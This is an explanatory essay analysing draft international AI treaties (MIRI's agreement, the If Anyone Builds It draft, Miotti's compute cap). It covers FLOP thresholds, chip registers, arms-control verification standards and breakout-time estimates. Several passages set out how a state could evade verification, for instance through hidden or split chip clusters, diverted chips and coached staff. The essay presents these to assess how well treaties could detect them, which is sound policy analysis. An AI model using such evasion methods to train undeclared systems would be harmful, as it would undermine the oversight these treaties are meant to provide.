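# Verifiability and State Control in Proposed International AI Treaties

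## What AI treaty proposals assume

Several groups have drafted international treaties that would stop states and companies from building AI systems far more capable than today's. The drafters mainly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they doubt anyone could control. Such a treaty would work much like an arms control agreement, in which each state gives something up on condition that the others do too, and wants evidence that they have. No international agreement in force both limits AI training and verifies the limit, although the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. The drafts have no track record, but readers can examine the assumptions they depend on.

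### Training, chips and FLOP

A current AI model is a collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what output it gives for each input. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means that computers repeatedly run it on large amounts of data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly. The initial run on a broad dataset is pre-training, and any later run that adapts the model is post-training. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is inference. The weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

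Training and inference normally run on AI chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. Treaty drafters use one of these chips, Nvidia's H100, as their unit of hardware. It performs about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. The total FLOP used in a training run measures its size, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, notes that a treaty can set its limit in either unit.

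In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Training FLOP is a proxy that people can define and count, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model.

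The case for regulating chips is that they are physical. The *Summary*, a plain-language account of the same agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. But frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues add that China is developing its own supply chain.

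### Three draft treaties

MIRI's Technical Governance Team released its proposed agreement, the most detailed of the three texts considered here, in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it under the same title in the July 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an Executive Council, with the two countries as its only initial members. They would also direct a Coalition Technical Body that does the daily work.

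Under Article IV, no party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a post-training run above 10²³. The lower post-training limit prevents substantial upgrades to existing models. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. They must also hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. The 10²⁴ limit is below the 2025 frontier, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

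Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, have fast connections between them or work together on a job. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The figure of 16 comes from simple arithmetic:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

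An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. At 8-bit precision, 16 H100s running at half their top speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore cross the first threshold but would find it impractical to cross the second.

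*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* closely resembles this text, with the same numerical limits and much of the same wording. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It describes the numbers as guesses and notes that 16 H100s is twice the limit that the book treats as clearly safe. Its governing body is a 15-seat council instead of a two-member one.

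The oldest and shortest of the three proposals, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which governments must regulate developers. These figures are not strictly comparable with MIRI's, because Miotti counts operations at 32-bit precision. He would also ban possessing and using systems above the cap, whereas MIRI's agreement would let people keep running existing models. By Scher and colleagues' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

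| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight of training above | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Clusters under monitoring | More than 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16 H100-equivalents | "Large concentrations", without a number; states report their own |
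| Limits on research | Work that materially advances toward ASI or undermines verification | Any improvement to frontier methods, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, decentralised training, AI chip design | None |
| Approval of a short-notice inspection | Consensus of the United States and China | Majority of a 15-seat council | Left to later negotiation |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

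Both longer drafts provide for challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. In the book's draft, a majority of the council could send inspectors over the objection of the state concerned. MIRI's draft requires consensus, so either founding member can block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI favors a small council because it matches where power over AI lies and can change the rules quickly. MIRI also expects both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That may well be realistic, but each country's assurance would then come mostly from what it can find out without the other's consent.

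### The argument in five premises

The proposals disagree about who should govern but mostly agree about why the scheme would work, though none sets out the reasoning as a single argument. One way to reconstruct it is to consider how someone could train a forbidden model. The developer could work outside the treaty's parties, or inside one of them, either in defiance of its government or with its backing. A government that cheats could use chips that other states do not know about, or misuse known chips. In every case, the other states must detect the violation while they can still act on it. The proposals rely on five assumptions to rule out these routes. Different articles of the MIRI agreement depend on each assumption and would fail if it were false.

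The *visibility assumption* is that the restricted activity needs AI chips that other states can find and count. If it is false, Article V (consolidation of chips) and Article VI (monitoring of chip production) fail. The register would then list only the clusters that governments chose to declare, and the FLOP limits in Article IV would constrain only those who chose to comply. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and ones with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By the formula above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The danger is reduced because the drafters deliberately set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. However, the legal limit is far tighter than foreign intelligence could enforce, so domestic authorities would have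 to enforce it where foreign intelligence could not.

The *workload assumption* is that a verifier can tell forbidden computing from permitted computing on chips it knows about. Article VII (verification of chip use) rests on this assumption, since even a complete register of chips would not show what the chips are doing. Existing AI services could continue, so inspectors would need to distinguish inference from training. One proposed method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 algorithms moves far more data between chips than inference does. If no method gives enough assurance, Article VII requires operators to switch the chips off. If the workload assumption is false, the parties would therefore lose the permitted uses of AI, which are a large part of the reason to join, before anyone could build ASI. That holds only while inference itself is harmless. Scher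 and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could advance ASI research much, and they warned that policing inference would be harder than policing training. Their judgment is more than a year old and needs to be reassessed with every generation of models.

The *timing assumption* is that verifiers will detect a violation early enough for others to respond before it pays off. Articles XI (disputes) and XII (protective actions) depend on this. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The others may then turn to sanctions, and as a last resort to cyber sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. If the violator finishes first, the response these articles authorise comes too late to stop it. The 12 months' notice in Article XV would also offer little protection, since a government close to success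 would have no reason to wait. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that letting chips exist shortens the time a violator needs. Dismantling the chips and the factories might extend that time to a decade or more, but the drafters judged the loss of useful AI too great.

The proposals also make a *control assumption*, that each state can make the developers in its jurisdiction comply. Without that control, a government could promise in good faith under Article IV not to permit large training runs while a company on its territory carried one out. The domestic enforcement agency that Article IX requires would also fail. The assumption has some support from precedent, and Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. Large developers are also easy to notice, with perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top companies worldwide. The drafters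 admit that a few people exploring an alternative to current methods on ordinary computers would be far harder to notice.

The *containment assumption* is that nobody outside the treaty's parties can do what the treaty forbids. The part of Article VI that denies AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties depends on this assumption. If outsiders can manage without those exports, the treaty has little left to stop them except Article XII's threat of force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may not be able to sign the treaty. The drafters propose the arrangement that already exists for nuclear material,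 under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Article VIII bans certain research to support the other articles. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability needs, and methods for training across scattered small clusters would make large facilities unnecessary. Either development would weaken both visibility and containment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats chip controls and research restrictions as the two pillars of the MIRI agreement, with the second filling a gap left by the first. Research has no equivalent of a chip that monitors can count, so Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, tracking of their employment, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Miotti's text has no research ban and relies instead on annual reviews, in which he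 expects states to lower the thresholds. Each reduction would require monitors to find smaller clusters.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners faced a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the research institute RAND was helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The usual method was to extend current trends, but this stopped working as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the beliefs inside an existing plan. It defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to act or plan very differently should it prove false. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls important assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is *vulnerable* if plausible events within the planning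 period could overturn it. The assumptions to worry about are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

The planner prepares signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for such assumptions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption weakening. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar uses the example of a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. Hedges are harder to devise because the planner has to rethink the plan as though the assumption had already failed.

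The method suits draft treaties because it works on a finished plan and does not require anyone to agree on the odds of success. For the same reason, it cannot settle whether a treaty is worth signing. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective. They also warned that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from an attempt to mislead. The second condition matters for AI treaties because a government with a hidden data centre would have good reason to make its electricity use and chip purchases look ordinary.

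MIRI's drafters come close to Dewar's way of thinking. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but add that "advancements in AI capabilities or development methods could hurt its efficacy". In Dewar's terms, they concede that some load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable. Scher and colleagues kept that sentence unchanged in the 2026 proceedings. Several of the agreement's articles already contain the kinds of actions Dewar describes. The ban on research into decentralised training is a shaping action to protect visibility, and the rule that operators must switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify is a hedge against the failure of the workload assumption.

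Signposts are the weakest part of the draft. Under Article XIII, the Coalition Technical Body may test newly trained models to judge whether the thresholds still make sense, but no one has to change the thresholds in response to the results. The body's Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

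## What makes verification good enough

### The effective verification standard

A state that signs a treaty can never be certain that its partners are complying. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability nobody could attain, and that they graded their confidence from very low to high. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is good enough. The best-known answer comes from the US Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range.

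Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, told the senators that effective verification meant that if the Soviets exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would find out early enough to react and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

Nitze acknowledged that this falls well short of certainty. Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, reported his testimony that the Soviets might hide some missiles and that no verification regime could rule this out. He argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable over time because the Soviets could not flight-test it. In 1990 the United States learned that it had missed some missiles. East Germany announced that it was scrapping SS-23s, a type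 covered by the treaty, and the Soviet Union turned out to have supplied 72 of them to three allies. By May 1991 the Soviets had eliminated 1,846 missiles under the treaty. By Nitze's standard, the SS-23s were probably not a failure of verification, since 72 shorter-range missiles did little to change the military balance, though anyone who wanted certainty would call them one.

Nitze's standard replaced an older one, at least in name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Reagan's officials thought this too lax. They expected the Soviets to break minor provisions too, and believed that letting them do so would hurt the United States politically. "Effective" verification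 was supposed to catch those violations as well. Yet Nitze's own definition covers only militarily significant violations, and the Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. Secretary of State James Baker made the difference explicit in 1992, when he added that verifiers should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, had argued in 1985 that the real disagreement was about military doctrine, because the adequate standard satisfied only people who saw no use in a marginal advantage between two huge arsenals.

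Nitze's definition combines three judgments: how large a violation must be to matter, how likely the verifier is to detect one that large, and whether a response can still deny the violator the benefit. A treaty can do well on two of these and still fail. For example, inspectors might be certain to discover a forbidden training run, but only a month after it ends, when it may be too late to deny the violator the benefit.

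Larger violations are more likely to be detected, since large clusters are far easier to find than small ones. Detecting a violation in time looks harder for AI than it was for missiles. A hidden missile lost value because its owner could not test it, but a developer can test a forbidden model in the same building where it was trained, and the weights do not decay. The time other states would have to respond depends on breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to a decisive result.

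Responding to a violation also takes political will. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts expected the United States not to respond even to Soviet violations it had detected. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that Washington had failed to react effectively since 1961. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, still makes this charge and says that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process. These are the views of committed critics, and Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate, judged the INF violations on the official list to be mostly sloppiness and disagreement over procedure. But the critics are right that better monitoring cannot save a treaty if a government would rather not know about a violation or would rather not disclose it.

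### The trade-off between transparency and security

States often refuse inspections that would make cheating easier to detect, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be discovered, and secure enough that inspections do not give the inspecting side too great a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. When the same access reveals both, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both requirements. The states then keep arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

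They set this out as a bargaining model in which one state can arm secretly and the other watches. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold only if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side could offer as a reward for complying. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with what it would get if caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

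As a hypothetical example, suppose the attempt costs almost nothing and has a 10% chance of success per period. If success is worth three times the reward for complying, a detection chance of about 22% is enough to sustain the deal. If it is worth eight times the reward, the watching state needs a detection chance of about 78%. Above ten times, even certain detection cannot sustain the deal, because a 10% chance of finishing first is worth more than the reward for complying.

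For AI treaties, much therefore depends on what governments believe about G. MIRI's drafters doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. A government that agreed would see no gain in building one, and modest verification would reassure its partners, provided they knew that it agreed. A government that thought it had a fair chance of controlling the system might value success above almost anything a treaty could offer. Better detection would not settle this disagreement. The model also assumes short periods and a small λ, so that the watching state can react quickly. For AI, this takes the timing assumption for granted.

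Inspections raise τ, but they also change how each side would fare in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could observe from outside, and agreed to inspections in the rare situations where they judged the trade-off mild.

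Factors other than the trade-off also influence whether states reach a deal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, sometimes with intensive verification.

An AI data centre looks like a severe case. Inspectors with full access could copy the weights and so obtain the model itself, whereas a photograph of a missile gives them only information about it. They might also see customers' data, or the work of military and intelligence agencies that use the same chips. The MIRI draft requires states to declare their chip clusters and allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so a complete register of sites would double as a list of targets. A government that feared an attack would have a reason to leave some chips undeclared, even if it never meant to train a forbidden model.

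Almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the problem this creates for states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. The same AI chips can serve both purposes in the same week. If a treaty banned the chips outright, a verifier would only need to find them. If it permits some uses, the verifier also has to know what the chips are doing, which brings inspectors much closer to the owner's secrets. SIPRI made the same point about a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons. A total halt to production and testing would have been highly verifiable, but a freeze that let states replace and modernise old weapons would have lost that advantage. The draft AI treaties let existing services continue, so they are the harder kind to verify.

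### Two designs for AI verification

Two reports from July 2025 propose avoiding the trade-off by having machines inspect other machines, so that a verifier learns little beyond whether an operator broke the rules. Miles Brundage contributed to both, and Aaron Scher, the first-named drafter of the MIRI agreement, contributed to one, so the reports' agreement with each other and with MIRI is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

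In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues find that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, and that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, above all weapons, face severe political obstacles. They conclude that governments can improve the prospects of later agreements by starting research and policy work now.

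Under one proposed scheme, states would build simple verification devices and install them in data centres. They would also set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the confidential records without revealing them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detection without giving the other side much military advantage. The scheme works only if the inspected state trusts that the devices contain no means of spying, and the inspecting state trusts that nobody has tampered with them.

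To make their conclusions robust, Harack and colleagues adopt four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small sites too.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so that a given amount of computing yields far more capable models.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes.
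- Future treaties may need to regulate even those secret uses in detail.

These four tests are demanding, but none concerns whether states would respond to a violation. The report's summary table rates the regulation of data centre computations as not verifiable if implemented today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. MIRI's drafters say their agreement would be technically sufficient today. The two positions are compatible only because MIRI would accept cruder methods, such as on-site inspectors and an order to switch off chips whose use they cannot verify. A treaty could start sooner on those terms, but states would give up more secrecy and lose more services.

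The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to cover both declared and hidden computing, and a full version of any one could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
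| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, for instance from power use, and trusted computers check that declared jobs account for it | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
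| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The personnel layers need little preparation, and states have used similar methods before. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For now, verification would depend mostly on the personnel layers, and nobody has measured how well they would work for AI.

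The design also covers a narrower problem than the treaty drafts. Baker and colleagues deal with computing that uses thousands of AI chips for multiple months. At the speeds used earlier for MIRI's thresholds, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit above which MIRI's draft bans training. Even if all six layers worked at that scale, they could still miss a run several times larger than the limit.

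### Adding up the layers

Combining imperfect methods is an old idea. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman imagined the Soviet Union developing a new missile in secret. It would have to conceal four stages that American intelligence could observe, including testing and production. They calculated that even if the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, the probability of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

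By the same calculation, six weak layers look strong together. If each detects 30% of violations, a figure chosen only for illustration, a violation escapes any one layer with probability 0.7. If the layers are also independent, it escapes all six with probability 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so together they detect about 88% of violations.

That result depends mostly on the layers being independent. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", but a clever violator would look for a single method that defeats several of them. If a government diverts a batch of chips before anyone has fitted devices to them or secured their built-in features, and runs them at a secret site, all three technical layers fail. The three personnel layers would still have a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of detecting the violation. But if one security service also picks the staff for their loyalty, coaches them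 for interviews and feeds false leads to foreign spies, the personnel layers could succeed or fail together. In that case, the chance of detection would fall to 30%, the same as for a single layer.

Adding layers of verification does not fix a weakness that all the layers share. If there is a 20% chance that the violator has found a way around every layer, six layers detect about 71% of violations, twelve detect about 79%, and no number of layers can detect more than 80%. Having experts attack the system in trials, as Baker and colleagues recommend, would be more useful because it could reveal the shared weakness.

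Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly signals a violation in 5% of years, a state that complies fully will face at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. SIPRI warned that a system designed to guarantee detection would be overwhelmed by ambiguities and undermine the confidence it was meant to build. In 1987, for example, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of the treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, after its own agencies had split three to three on the evidence. The administration had misjudged how the geology of the Soviet test site affected seismic readings, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, believes politics influenced the accusation. Such a mistake would be more dangerous under an AI treaty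 that gives the accused state only days to explain itself.

A combined figure of 88% also doesn't measure how soon the detection happens. Timing mattered less for Milburn and Watman, because they estimated that a major weapons programme takes ten years or more to go from research to deployment. A whistleblower who came forward after a year would have left plenty of time to stop a Soviet missile, but might be far too late to stop a training run.

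### Defining a significant violation

Nitze's standard depends on knowing which violations are significant, and one can fairly object that nobody knows this for AI. The drafts define a violation by setting a limit in FLOP, but nobody has established how that limit relates to danger. A run at twice the limit might produce nothing of interest, while a run just below it, with better algorithms, might produce something dangerous. Baker and colleagues similarly note that even perfect verification that a developer stayed below a limit would not show that the limit addresses the concern behind it. Without knowing which violations matter, no one can say what detection rate is good enough or how quickly violations must be detected.

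Nuclear negotiators faced a version of this problem and still concluded treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written before the INF Treaty, observed that the meaning of "serious violation" had been subject to debate and compromise for 25 years. SIPRI rightly concluded that no general answer exists and that states must negotiate one for each agreement. But this offers limited reassurance for AI. American and Soviet officials disagreed about margins, but they could both roughly measure military power in missiles and warheads, and each side had so many that a few dozen more changed little. AI has no equivalent measure, and if the treaty's supporters are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could be decisive.

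A more promising reply is to set the limit well below the level at which anyone expects danger. Verifiers then don't need to know exactly where the danger begins and can treat any violation as an early warning, much as James Baker wanted patterns of marginal violations detected before they threatened American security. Treaty drafters can also make obstruction itself a violation, so that a state that turns inspectors away breaks the treaty whatever it was hiding. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already works on a similar presumption.

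MIRI's draft takes this approach, which has two drawbacks. Verifiers must look for smaller clusters, and the safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. A violation that was insignificant when the parties signed could become significant a few years later, even if the treaty's limit stayed the same.

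## Breakout time in AI agreements

### The Iran deal's one-year target

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one nuclear weapon, starting from what it already has. For uranium, it equals the remaining enrichment work divided by the product of the number of centrifuges and the output of each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the rough amount needed for one weapon.

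The best-known use of breakout time is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and wanted to lengthen it to at least a year, for ten years. They thought a year would give inspectors time to notice a breakout attempt and governments time to respond, by force if necessary. The deal lengthened breakout time by limiting each factor used to calculate it. Iran could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of an old design, and could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium compound, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

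The target covered only the time needed to produce enough uranium for one weapon. It left out the time needed to build a bomb and fit it to a missile, so it understated how long a usable weapon would take. It also left out secret enrichment plants, which could have brought Iran close to a bomb while the official figure was still a year. The deal dealt with secret plants separately, by monitoring uranium mines and centrifuge workshops and by giving inspectors a way to get into suspected sites within 24 days.

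Iran's one-year breakout time under the deal was meant to be temporary. President Obama said in 2015 that it could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran could install better centrifuges. It shrank much sooner, after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In February 2023, the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. By then Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

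These figures all describe an open breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants and accepts that everyone will soon know. Other governments then have nearly the whole breakout time to act. In a secret breakout, which analysts sometimes call a "sneak-out", they have only the time that remains after someone notices the work.

### What an AI estimate has to specify

Quantifying breakout time for an AI treaty requires specifying where the violator starts, what result would be decisive, and how long the other states need to react.

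The starting stock includes models, chips and methods. A state that still holds the weights of a frontier model does not begin from nothing, and neither does one whose engineers remember how they trained it. The finish should be a capability, such as an AI system that can do AI research without people, or one that could disable another state's defences. The other states, meanwhile, are in time only if:

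time to detect + time to agree + time to respond < breakout time

The middle term is easy to forget. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the accused state's deadlines for replying allow up to six and a half days to pass between detecting a violation and starting to decide what to do about it.

An open AI breakout would be simple to carry out. The government would expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres, which already have the chips, the power supply and probably the staff. In a secret breakout, the government would use undeclared chips, or use declared chips and misreport what they were being used for.

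### Working out the time

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a reasonable assumption is that an H100 achieves 40% of its top 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about 290 days.

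| Number of H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These figures are rough. Every run would finish 2.5 times sooner at the 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation underlying the treaty's 16-chip limit. But the whole process would take longer than the formula gives, because the formula, like the Iran target, covers only one part of it. It leaves out preparing the data, failed experiments and testing the finished model.

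The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-usable material within about a month. If inspectors visited a 10,000-chip site monthly, its operator could start a 10²⁴ run after they left and finish almost four weeks before they returned. A run started at a random moment would have about a 10% chance of being under way at the next visit. Inspectors might still find traces afterwards, such as logs or a power bill, but the model would already be finished. Monthly visits look much better against a 10²⁶ run on the same chips, since inspectors would come nine times before it ended. The 20 challenge inspections a year in Scher and colleagues' draft average one every 18 days across a whole country.

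Periodic visits can catch long runs but not short ones, so large declared sites need something closer to continuous monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware, and predicts that this would make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for a run that uses most of a site's chips, but less so for one that uses a small share. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 700,000 chip-hours, and a site with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours in a year. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough for 12 forbidden runs.

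The chips counted in the formula can also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that a state trying to cheat would have good reason to divide its training this way. The formula gives two such sites the same three days as a single site of 10,000 chips, but this is a minimum because it leaves out the delay from communication between sites.

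### Why the estimate is less stable than the nuclear one

Iran's breakout time depended on its equipment and its stock of uranium, and inspectors could count both. An estimate of breakout time for AI could be wrong by a large factor even if inspectors counted everything correctly.

Developers can further train frontier models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone who downloads it starts with a model trained with about five times the compute the agreement allows. The agreement's lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is meant to cover this case, but it is quicker to reach. 10,000 chips would reach it in seven hours, and 16 chips would reach it in six months. A published frontier model resembles a stock of partly enriched uranium that anyone can copy for free. It is uncertain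 how much capability 10²³ FLOP of further training would add, and this probably depends more on the training method than on the amount of compute.

AI can also speed up AI research, whereas enriched uranium does not help design a better centrifuge. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, shows how such a loop would affect timing. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about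 15 months and the second half about three. A verifier who saw a violator halfway along and assumed steady progress would therefore expect the second half to take another 15 months.

The largest uncertainty is when breakout is complete. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but AI has no equivalent figure, and there is no agreement about what would count as decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first because its research is faster. The follower broke out if overtaking the leader counts as decisive, but it gained no decisive advantage if only reaching the final milestone first counts.

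### Published estimates of covert projects

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Under the scenario's recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to limit AI development in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the group expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. It adds that, by the group's estimate, if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to train the most dangerous AI it could, an intelligence explosion (the feedback loop of AI improving AI) that gave it a decisive advantage would take "somewhere north of a decade".

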